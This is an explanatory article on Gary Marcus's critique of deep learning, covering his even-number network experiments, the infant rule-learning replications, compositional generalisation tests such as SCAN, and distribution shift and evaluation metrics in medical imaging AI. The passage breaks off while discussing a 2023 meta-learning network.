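# Gary Marcus's critique of deep learning and what it means for medical imaging

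## What Marcus claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University, and a persistent critic of deep learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Deep learning trains a many-layered neural network on examples, adjusting its connection weights to reduce its error. Marcus argues that these networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on cases that differ more, so deep learning alone cannot produce reliable AI. In 2019 he and Max Little applied the argument to radiology, where a network's mistakes can harm patients. Researchers have since tested image-reading networks at new hospitals, in clinical trials and in daily use, so medical imaging is one of the better fields for judging how much of the critique is right.

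Marcus came to the subject from psychology. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay in Nautilus, he says he has argued about the human mind and the best way to build AI since he was a graduate student at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker. He also founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that used deep learning and that Uber later bought. Lately he has turned to policy. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his view that AI will lead to deaths and that self-regulation is not enough.

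Marcus's best-known statement of the critique appeared in January 2018, about five years after a deep network's results on the ImageNet object-recognition challenge had made the method famous. Marcus (2018) wrote *Deep Learning* for both researchers and lay readers, to "temper some irrational exuberance" and to ask what the field needed next. He concluded that deep learning needs help from other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can solve unfamiliar problems with human-like flexibility. Because that claim is about intelligence in general, the paper bears less directly on the much narrower question of whether a network can find pneumonia on an X-ray.

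### How a network learns to label an image

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. The input units hold the image, one number per pixel, and the output units stand for the possible labels. The hidden layers lie between them. Each connection between units has a weight, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes a number on. Once the weights are fixed, the network is a function from pixels to labels, which Marcus calls a mapping.

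Training is the search for good weights. Suppose the task is to detect pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the network's output is a probability p. If the patient has pneumonia, a common choice of error for that image is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. For a healthy patient the error is −log(1 − p). A procedure called back-propagation works out, for every weight w, how much the total error L would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

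w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The computer repeats this many times over the training images. No one specifies what pneumonia looks like. The network can use any pattern of pixels that lowers the error, so it can come to depend on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as the mark a particular scanner leaves on its images.

Most image networks have one piece of knowledge built in, which is convolution. The network slides one small grid of weights across the whole image and records how strongly each patch matches it, instead of learning separate weights for each part of the image. A grid that responds to a small bright spot in the top left will therefore respond to the same spot in the bottom right. Marcus counts this as a real solution to one kind of generalisation, recognising the same object wherever it appears in the image.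 It does not cover a new viewpoint. Engineers commonly handle other kinds of variation with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored or brighter ones. Training takes a lot of data. The 2012 ImageNet network had 60 million weights and learned from about a million images in roughly a thousand categories.

A medical image classifier is the same kind of network as other image classifiers, trained with different labels. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used the same network design, a standard fifty-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, assess breast density on mammograms and find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Expert radiologists labelled one of their chest X-ray collections by hand, while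 the labels for another were extracted from written radiology reports.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers typically split their images into three sets. They fit the network's weights on a training set and use a validation set to monitor progress and avoid overfitting, where a network learns accidents of its training images that do not recur elsewhere. They hold back a test set until the end. But if they return to the same test set over many rounds of improvement, information from it leaks into the design and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

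### The ten challenges

Against this background Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning as it stood:

1. It is data-hungry, and needs thousands or even billions of examples where a person can learn a rule from one definition.
2. It is shallow and transfers poorly, so that a trained skill often fails when the task changes slightly.
3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
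4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the text does not contain the answer.
5. It is not transparent: its weights have no labels that a person could read.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge, such as Newton's laws in a task about falling towers.
7. It cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. It works well as an approximation, but users often cannot fully trust its answers.
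10. It is difficult to engineer with, because success in one setting guarantees little in another.

Most of the list can be reduced to three claims. One is brittleness, meaning that a small change to the input, which a person would ignore, can change the network's answer. Challenges 2, 9 and 10 fall under this claim. Marcus's examples include lightly defaced stop signs that networks classified as speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle classified as a rifle. In this paper, he called deep learning "easily fooled" and used "brittle" only for older kinds of AI.

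Challenges 3, 4 and 6 concern missing compositional structure. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words, and a system that treats a sentence as a flat list has no direct way to represent who is leaving whom. People handle such cases by applying rules that combine parts. They can also apply a new rule at once. Anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say whether a friend has one. Handling new combinations of familiar parts this way is called compositional generalisation.

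The remaining claim is that deep learning generalises poorly beyond its training distribution, which is the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. This claim covers data hunger and the stable-world assumption. It also covers the confusion of correlation with causation, for the practical reason that a correlation with no cause behind it is liable to stop holding when the setting changes. Marcus's own term is the training space, the region around the training examples within which a network generalises. A network interpolates when it answers for cases inside this space and extrapolates when it answers for cases outside it. Marcus took the idea of a training space from his 1997 experiments, in which small networks trained on even numbers failed on odd ones.

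The sorting is rough and has no place for transparency. Marcus named medical diagnosis as a field where opacity could be a liability, but thought it unclear how much the problem would matter in the long run. He did think failure outside the training space caused most of the other problems, including the need for large amounts of data and how easily networks fail on doctored inputs. If that is correct, evidence on one of the three claims is evidence on all of them. If not, some of the claims could be true and others false. For example, a network might learn to combine words well and still fail on images from a new scanner.

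### What he did not claim

Marcus wanted to use deep learning alongside symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and variables. A system that combines the two is called neuro-symbolic. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, a good tool in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. An equation such as f = ma gives the right answer even for values nobody has tried before, and he found this kind of generalisation missing in neural networks. When Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, accused him of hating it, Marcus replied in the Nautilus essay that it was "a terrific tool" for some problems, particularly perceptual classification, but no panacea. He wrote that he did hate the notion that deep learning has no demonstrable limits.

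Nine of the ten headings in the 2018 paper contain the words "thus far". The exception is the eighth, on stable worlds, which Marcus derived from the logic of the method. The phrase limits the other nine charges to the networks of 2018, so later progress cannot show that those charges were false when he made them. For the same reason, they are not by themselves a reason to distrust a network built in 2026.

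Marcus said deep learning excels when there are a limited number of categories, enough data, and a test set that closely resembles the training set, and these conditions matter more for medicine. Reading a scan for a named disease largely fits them. The input is a picture, the answer is often yes or no, and large archives of labelled images exist for some diseases. By the paper's own standard, deep learning should do well in radiology, and any objection has to rest mainly on whether new patients' scans resemble the training scans. Marcus was more guarded when he spoke of medicine directly. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations*, he said that 80% accuracy might do for advertising but not for medical diagnosis. He was asking for a higher standard in medicine, which leaves open whether a network can meet it.

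### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a system's training data and that of the cases it is used on. When the shift develops over time at one site, it is usually called drift. Castro and colleagues classify distribution shifts by which part of the relation between an image X and its label Y has changed.

Sometimes only the images differ. A hospital might train a network to outline brain tumours on high-resolution research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, then use it on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines (acquisition shift). Or it might train the network mostly on older patients, then use it on younger ones, whose brains differ in size and appearance (population shift). Machine-learning researchers often call both covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the probability of disease given the image,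 P(Y|X), stays the same.

In prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but diseased and healthy patients still look as they did before. This happens, for example, when a pneumonia classifier is trained on a collection in which half the X-rays show the disease and then used where one in twenty does.

The hardest case is a change in the relationship between image and disease. A disease may appear differently in the anatomy of a new population (manifestation shift), or two hospitals may label the same image differently because one uses senior radiologists and the other uses trainees (annotation shift). Developers can correct for prevalence shift by reweighting if they know the new frequency of a disease, but Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for annotation shift short of laborious relabelling.

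In practice, several things tend to change at once. In one comparison of skin photographs in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the original images came from US clinics and the new ones from Australia and New Zealand, so the patients, the frequency of disease and the season all differed. Telling the causes apart matters because a change of scanner can alter a network's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for disease frequency can make a system much worse when the real problem is the scanner.

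Marcus's argument about extrapolation applies to some of these changes more than others. If a disease only becomes rarer, every new image may still lie inside the training space, and the network may still rank patients correctly even though its probabilities are wrong. A new scanner can produce images outside that space, where nobody can guarantee how the network will perform. The boundary is usually hard to locate in advance, so it is important to measure performance on the new images.

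### Measuring a classifier

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with ADNEX, a conventional statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The arithmetic is the same for a deep network. Of the 894 women in the example, 434 had cancer, and a woman was flagged if her estimated probability was 10% or more. The model flagged 414 of the 434 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%, and cleared 296 of the 460 benign tumours, a specificity of 64%. The threshold is a medical choice. Setting it at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each operation on a cancer, and a higher threshold would spare more women surgery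 but miss more cancers.

Neither figure is the probability that a flagged woman has cancer. In this group, 414 of the 578 flagged women (72%) had cancer. Suppose the sensitivity and specificity were the same in a clinic where only 5% of the tumours were malignant. Among 1,000 women, the model would flag about 48 correctly and 339 incorrectly, so roughly one in eight flagged women would have cancer. Prevalence shift can therefore change the proportion of flagged women who have cancer even when the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

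The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91, so if a doctor picked at random one woman with a cancer and one with a benign tumour, the woman with the cancer would have the higher estimate about 91 times in 100. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though every patient would then appear to be safe.

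Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of cancer will turn out to have it. ADNEX did worse on this measure. Its estimates added up to about 353 cancers, but the women had 434, or 23% more. Developers can often correct such an error by rescaling the outputs, but rescaling doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot raise the AUC.

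All these numbers depend on whose scans are used in the test. Internal validation uses unseen cases from the training sites, such as mammograms that a hospital held back when it trained a network on the rest. External validation uses cases from other sites, such as another hospital's mammograms. (The "validation set" that developers use during training is something different.) Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, connect internal validation with reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation with whether a model works in other settings. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling any model "validated", because performance varies between places and over time, and nobody can prove a model permanently valid.

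An internal test keeps new cases close to the training cases, as Marcus's conditions require, and an external test relaxes that condition. The two can give very different results. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* (2021) describes a network that detects lesions in pictures from a capsule endoscope, a camera that the patient swallows. On 80,000 internal test images, its AUC was 0.998, its sensitivity 97% and its specificity 99%. On 256,591 external images, the AUC was still 0.922 and the sensitivity 90%, but specificity fell to 76%, so the network wrongly flagged 24% of normal images, up from about 1%.

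## The argument from small networks

Marcus ran his even-number experiments in the late 1990s on networks with a few dozen units. Psychologists were then arguing about whether the mind uses rules. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, had trained networks to form English past tenses and to predict the next word of a sentence, without programming in rules for either task. Some of them concluded that psychology could do without rules and symbols, a position that Steven Pinker and Alan Prince named eliminative connectionism. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) argues that such networks cannot learn certain very simple rules that people learn easily. *Can connectionism save constructivism?* (Marcus, 1998) examines whether networks can explain how children gain new kinds of mental representation through learning.

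### Copying even numbers

Marcus trained a small network to copy numbers, which meant learning the identity function, f(x) = x. The network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and each number went in as ten binary digits, one per input unit. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned to copy them all. He then trained a network on even numbers only and tested it on odd ones. As Marcus retells it in the 2018 paper, the network could copy some even numbers it had never seen but failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example.

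The digits of a four-digit binary number stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 6 is 0110, 14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111. Every even number ends in 0. If the training examples are all even, the last input unit is always 0, and so is the correct value of the last output unit.

On the input side, this means that some weights never change. Back-propagation changes the weight of a connection by

Δw = η · δ · a

where a is the activity of the unit that the connection starts from, δ is the error signal at the unit it leads to, and η is again the step size. For the last input unit, a is 0 in every example. Its outgoing weights therefore receive no gradient and keep the random values they had before training.

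The last output unit does get trained, but only ever in one direction. In these networks the error signal at an output unit is

δ = (t − o) · o · (1 − o)

where t is the correct value and o is the actual output, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that early in training o is 0.5, that a hidden unit with activity 0.8 feeds into it, and that η is 0.1. The correct value is 0, so δ is −0.125 and the weight changes by −0.01. Every other example also pushes the weight down, because t is never 1, and the output sinks towards 0 whatever the input. When 1111 arrives, the first three output units copy their digits and the last one stays off. The result is 1110, or 14. The final 1 does reach the hidden units, through weights that still have their random starting values, but no example has ever trained the last output unit to switch on.

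Marcus tried other learning rates, more hidden units, more hidden layers and different orders of training examples, but none of them helped. Training one output unit can affect the others because they can all use the hidden units' combinations of the input digits. But each output unit has its own weights from the hidden units, and the formula for changing those weights doesn't include the other outputs' errors, a property Marcus called training independence. However useful the hidden combinations are, the last output unit can't learn when to switch on because none of the training examples require it to be on.

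To check whether the network had failed only because a 1 in the last place was completely new to it, Marcus trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd ones included, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers, such as by turning 11001 into 10011. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), describes a similar test. A network with a switch for "copy" or "invert" learned to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers, but practised copying only on numbers in which one particular digit was 0. It then failed to copy 1111, even though it had seen a 1 in every position while learning to invert.

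### From digits to rules

For inputs made up of yes-or-no features, the 1998 paper defines the training space as the set of inputs whose feature values each occurred somewhere in training. After training on 101 and 011, for example, the input 111 is inside the space, because each position held a 1 in at least one training input. The number 15, written in binary as 1111, is outside the space of the even numbers because none of them ends in 1.

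Networks of the period did generalise inside this space. Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network was trained on 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom. It then got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. But those four facts were about people who had already appeared in the training facts. Each person had their own unit, so a new person would have needed a new, untrained unit.

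Marcus concluded from cases like these that a network that learns each output separately does not learn a rule over variables, meaning a rule that applies in the same way to whatever value is put in. His argument concerns rules that hold for every value and give each value its own output, such as copying the input or adding "-ing" to any English verb. Noticing that a new input resembles familiar ones isn't enough to apply such a rule, because the right answer is also new. He trained a word-predicting network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People tend to answer "blicket". The network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip", and sometimes made no strong prediction.

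The "schmister" definition is also a rule over variables, since it applies to any two people. The example is a slightly unfair comparison with networks, because the person gets a definition while the network has to work from examples. A puzzle in the 1998 paper is a fairer comparison. If W X H becomes H X W, and H K X becomes X K H, what does S O C become? People answer C O S at once, although neither example contains an S, an O or a C, and they can do the same with squiggles that are not letters.

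People don't always generalise this freely. Marcus cited an experiment by Zoubin Ghahramani and colleagues in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the visual feedback at one or two locations. The participants adjusted their aim, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance from those locations. Marcus accepted that networks without rules over variables might be good models of skills like this, but his argument was about cases in which people do extend a rule to everything.

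### What the infants did

Adults have had a lifetime of practice with patterns when they see a puzzle like S O C. Seven-month-old infants have had far less, so evidence that they learn abstract rules would better show what a learner needs at the start. Marcus and three colleagues reported such evidence in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999).

Sixteen infants listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech made up of three-syllable "sentences". Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". Then a light flashed to one side while a loudspeaker behind it repeated a test sentence made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", and the researchers measured how long the infant looked towards it. They expected infants who had learned a pattern to look longer when a sentence broke it. On average the infants looked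 for 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 showed this preference.

Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. The infants might have learned a sequence of speech sounds, such as voiced, unvoiced, voiced, instead of the abstract pattern. The second experiment therefore used new syllables, chosen so that the sound features distinguishing the test syllables had not varied during training. Again, 15 of 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern. Another possibility was that the infants had noticed only whether a syllable was immediately repeated, which happens in ABB but not in ABA. The third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

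The standard word-predicting network could not distinguish the familiar pattern from the unfamiliar one when the syllables were new. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants have at least two ways of learning, one for tracking statistics and one for learning algebra-like rules. They added that the problem was "not with neural networks per se" but with the designs popular at the time.

### The connectionists' replies

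Connectionists answered with their own models, at least nine in less than a year by Marcus's count. Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes added a second hidden layer to the standard network and froze some of its weights during the test. Their network learned new sentences faster when they followed the old pattern, which could explain the infants' preference without any rule. Marcus replied that the network depended on which particular syllable came last. He and Shoba Bandi Rao found a case where this mattered. After training on the ABA pattern, with "wo fe wo" among the new sentences, the network's behaviour implied that infants would look longer at "fe wo fe" than at "fe wo wo", but the infants looked longer at "fe wo wo".

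Other models reproduced the original result, but Marcus argued that each contained a rule. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained their network with a signal that was 1 when two syllables were the same and 0 otherwise, so the training signal contained the rule. Thomas Shultz used one unit for each position in the sentence and a different number for each syllable, such as 1 for "ga" and 3 for "li". A connection with a weight of 1 then copies whatever syllable is in that position, which is what a rule over variables does. Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga gave their network units that measured how similar two syllables were, and these units worked for any pair of syllables without training.

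The last of these models raises what seems to be the best objection to the infant study. If an infant's hearing already registers that one syllable repeats another, then the infant hears AAB as "same, different" and ABB as "different, same", and ordinary statistical learning can tell them apart. Marcus answered that detecting a repetition itself takes a rule over variables, because the listener has to store one item and compare it with the next, whatever the items are. A model by Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus supports him. They built it with and without a short-term store and a comparison step, and only the version that had them reproduced the infants' behaviour. Connectionists did not accept that their models were rules in disguise, as shown by a 1999 letter to *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* titled *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*. By then both sides agreed that something had to compare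 syllables, and much of the remaining dispute was about whether to call it a rule.

The infant result has since become doubtful. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) repeated the ABA and ABB comparison with the original recordings, testing 96 infants in four laboratories, and found no difference in looking times. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old in 30 laboratories, using more varied procedures. It also found no effect, and its Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against one. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and again found no evidence of it.

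Some evidence still supports the 1999 result. Dozens of studies had reported similar effects before these large replications. Hochmann, Carey and Mehler (2018) used coloured shapes instead of syllables, and the relation between successive shapes predicted where a puppet would appear. Seven-month-olds learned and generalised a rule based on "same", though not one based on "different". But 839 infants are much stronger evidence than three groups of 16, and it would be unwise to rely on the 1999 result now. Marcus cited it in the 2018 paper to show that people need very little data to learn an abstract rule, and he had argued since 1998 that the machinery for such rules must be innate. Both claims are weaker without it. The infant results don't affect the evidence that the networks fail or that adults answer C O S with ease.

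### What the even numbers leave open

The training examples don't rule out 14 as a correct answer. They give outputs only for the eight even four-digit binary numbers. Each of the eight odd numbers could still have any of 16 outputs, so 16⁸ functions, about 4.3 billion, fit the examples perfectly. These include copying the input and copying it with the last digit set to 0, which is what the network learned. Both fit the examples equally well, so the choice between them depends on the assumptions built into the learner.

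Marcus made this point himself in 1998. He gave the rule "if x is even, answer x; otherwise answer x − 1" as one that a truly general learner would have to be able to learn, and wrote that the network was not "wrong" in any absolute sense, since the last digit was never 1 in the training examples. He objected that people make a different guess, which matters a great deal if the network is supposed to model the human mind. For someone who only wants a network that works, the practical lesson is that training examples cannot rule out an unwanted function that agrees with all of them, so the designer has to supply either different examples or a better assumption.

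Weight sharing is one way to supply the assumption. Suppose that every output digit is computed from the input digit in the same place, using the same weight w and the same constant b:

oᵢ = σ(w · xᵢ + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the simplest possible convolution, with a window one digit wide. Even numbers contain plenty of 1s in the first three places, and these push w up until a 1 produces a 1. The last place uses the same w, so the network now copies 15 correctly without ever having seen an odd number. The learning procedure is still back-propagation.

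Critics of early drafts of the 1998 paper proposed something similar, a single input unit and output unit that move along the digits one at a time. Marcus agreed that it would copy any number, but he saw it as the symbolic program "for each digit, copy the digit" built out of network parts. In the 2018 paper, he granted that convolution solves one class of problems like his, but denied that the solution was general. For example, a small window that does the same thing in every place doesn't help with reversing the digits, because the last output depends on the first input and the first output on the last. A designer would have to know what different assumption that task requires and build it in.

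The choice of encoding can also remove the problem. If a single unit holds the whole number as its activity, one connection with a weight of 1 copies 15 as easily as 14. Marcus accepts this too, and again says that the unit is acting as a variable. Such a network can learn rules of the form f(x) = mx + b, but not a list of arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers. Elman suggested the opposite approach, spreading each word over many units so that a new word would reuse familiar ones. Marcus pointed out that these patterns can become ambiguous when a network has to represent several words at once. If four words have the codes 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101, activating the first and last together gives 1111, and so does activating the middle two.

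Marcus counts any network that succeeds as having implemented a rule, which can make his claim look impossible to refute. He denied that the argument was circular, on the grounds that it concerns learning. Some setting of an ordinary network's weights would compute the copying function, but training on even numbers does not find that setting. This defence seems fair, and it also shows that the result is narrow. By his own account, it covers networks that train each connection weight independently, on inputs coded so that part of the task never comes up in training. He wrote that other networks, with explicit variables built in, could readily generalise outside the training space.

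Marcus blamed the "local" way back-propagation adjusts each weight. But the same learning procedure succeeds in the copying example with shared weights, which suggests that the wiring matters at least as much. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, is broadly sympathetic to Marcus but also doubts that a more global kind of training would solve the problem. Tsimenidis goes too far, however, in calling the failure of neural networks to extrapolate "absolute", since a neural network with one shared weight gets 15 right.

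Marcus now applies the experiment much more broadly. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described it as an early example of what is now called distribution shift, and said that approximating a function is different from learning it. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he traces today's systems' trouble with unusual cases to the same local training. This is an analogy that the 1998 derivation does not establish. The derivation needs an input unit that was always 0 in training and an output unit that never had to switch on. The training data for a network that detects pneumonia include many examples of both labels, and nearly every pixel is dark in some images and bright in others. If we extend the 1998 definition of the training space from yes-or-no features to shades of grey, most X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner would fall inside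 that space, where Marcus left open how well a network would do. In the 2018 paper he described the space more loosely, as a cloud of points around the training examples. An unfamiliar scan can fall outside such a cloud, but no equation shows that the network must then fail on it, so only testing can show whether it does.

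## Controlled tests of transfer and compositional generalisation

Tests of generalisation are most informative when the experimenters control the training data. If they generate every possible question from a small set of rules, they know exactly how a test question differs from the training examples, so they can tell which kind of difference makes a network fail. Most of these experiments use made-up languages and puzzles, and many go back to a 1988 argument about human thought.

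### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that some abilities always come together. Any English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book would lack it, because a person can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. They might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

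Systematicity is easy to explain if sentences are built from parts. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, so anyone who knows the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" can produce both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must have parts too, since anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. In a neural network, a link between two units means only that one activates the other. A network could have unrelated units for John as the person who loves and John as the person who is loved, and nothing in its design would guarantee that it could handle both sentences. If the units for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as objects, and loving and hating are all active, the network also has no record of whether John loves Mary or Sally.

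Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired up to work as an ordinary symbol-processing computer, but said that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents this as a dilemma in which networks either fail to reproduce human compositional behaviour or succeed by implementing a symbolic system. Experiments on behaviour mainly test the first possibility. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the original challenge was to explain why human minds are always systematic, which a network that happens to pass a test doesn't do. Anyone who wants to use a network, though, mainly needs to know whether it gets new cases right.

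### The experiments Marcus relied on

In the 2018 paper, Marcus used the video game Breakout to argue that networks learn less than they appear to. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a popular video, DeepMind's game-playing system realised after 240 minutes of training that digging a tunnel through the wall was the best tactic. Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested a later DeepMind system on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that the system had no concept of a wall, only responses that worked in the scenes it had practised. In the same work, Vicarious proposed a rival method that coped with several such changes, although it had not been shown to play as many different games.

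Marcus's example from reading was a study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested networks that answered questions by picking out words in a passage. They added an irrelevant sentence to each passage. One passage said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and a network correctly named him as the quarterback. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Across sixteen networks, sentences like this cut mean accuracy from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang wrote the sentences to look like answers, so the result shows how networks handle misleading text more than how often they fail on ordinary text.

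The evidence closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument came from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They created a set of 20,910 commands called SCAN, using a vocabulary of only 13 words, and trained networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example:

"jump opposite left and walk thrice" → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Here "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read the command one word at a time. Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions on several splits, or ways of dividing the commands between training and test.

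| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, plus commands with other verbs | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" by itself, plus commands with other verbs | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

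The networks generalised well on the random split. Even when one of them trained on only 4% of the commands, it got about 93% of the rest right. The two verbs gave different results because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks saw it in many combinations, whereas they saw JUMP only by itself. The network had not learned that jumping is the same kind of action as running. Its internal representation of "run" was very similar to that of "look", but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command.

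Lake and Baroni accepted that this might be asking too much, since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" combines with other words the way "walk" does. So they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. With 8 different examples, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could learn to use the new verb, but it needed dozens of examples, and Lake and Baroni suspected that people would need none. The mistakes were also odd. In the "turn left" test, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

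The networks struggled with length partly because they ended their outputs too early. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct output length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, which is still poor for a task with no new words or rules.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that did substantially better with the new verb because it processed a word's grammatical role and meaning separately. Convolutional networks also improved on recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

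### Practice at combining words

In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to look for general rules if it practised on many small languages with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a standard transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and changing only its training. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

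The network trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. Four made-up words stood for colours and three stood for operations on them. In each episode the network received up to 14 worked examples and had to answer new questions in the same language. The words changed meaning between episodes, so the network had to work out each meaning from the examples instead of memorising it. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights and tested it on a language they had held back. In that language, one operation repeated a colour three times, another surrounded one colour with a second colour, and the third swapped the order of whatever came before and after it.

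Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The network averaged 82.4% when its answers were sampled at random from its output probabilities, and the best of its ten training runs reached 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, though this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like mistakes in its training, at about the rate people made them.

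They also applied the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of the words during training. An ordinary transformer got only 0.7% of the new "jump" commands right, no better than the recurrent networks of 2017. With meta-learning, the same design got 99.8% right. This is good evidence against the view that ordinary networks can't learn to use a new word in familiar patterns. It also shows that switching to a transformer was not enough without a change in training.

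On the length split, however, the meta-trained network got every command wrong. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni explained that the method works when a new language resembles those in training, even if the questions are new, but that it will not let a standard network handle unfamiliar kinds of language. This is close to Marcus's claim, applied to whole languages instead of single examples.

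Large language models might get this kind of practice from their ordinary training, which is mainly predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that Lake and Baroni's supplementary material reports a score of only 58% on the colour task for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Models have since improved a great deal on reasoning benchmarks, so the figure is weak evidence about those of 2026.

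### A closer look at the 2023 network

Lake and Baroni tested their network on only a handful of complex questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version reported as perfectly systematic on 100 randomly generated questions in the same test language, each with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly for all the pairings and 24 for some of them. It got the other 25 wrong every time.

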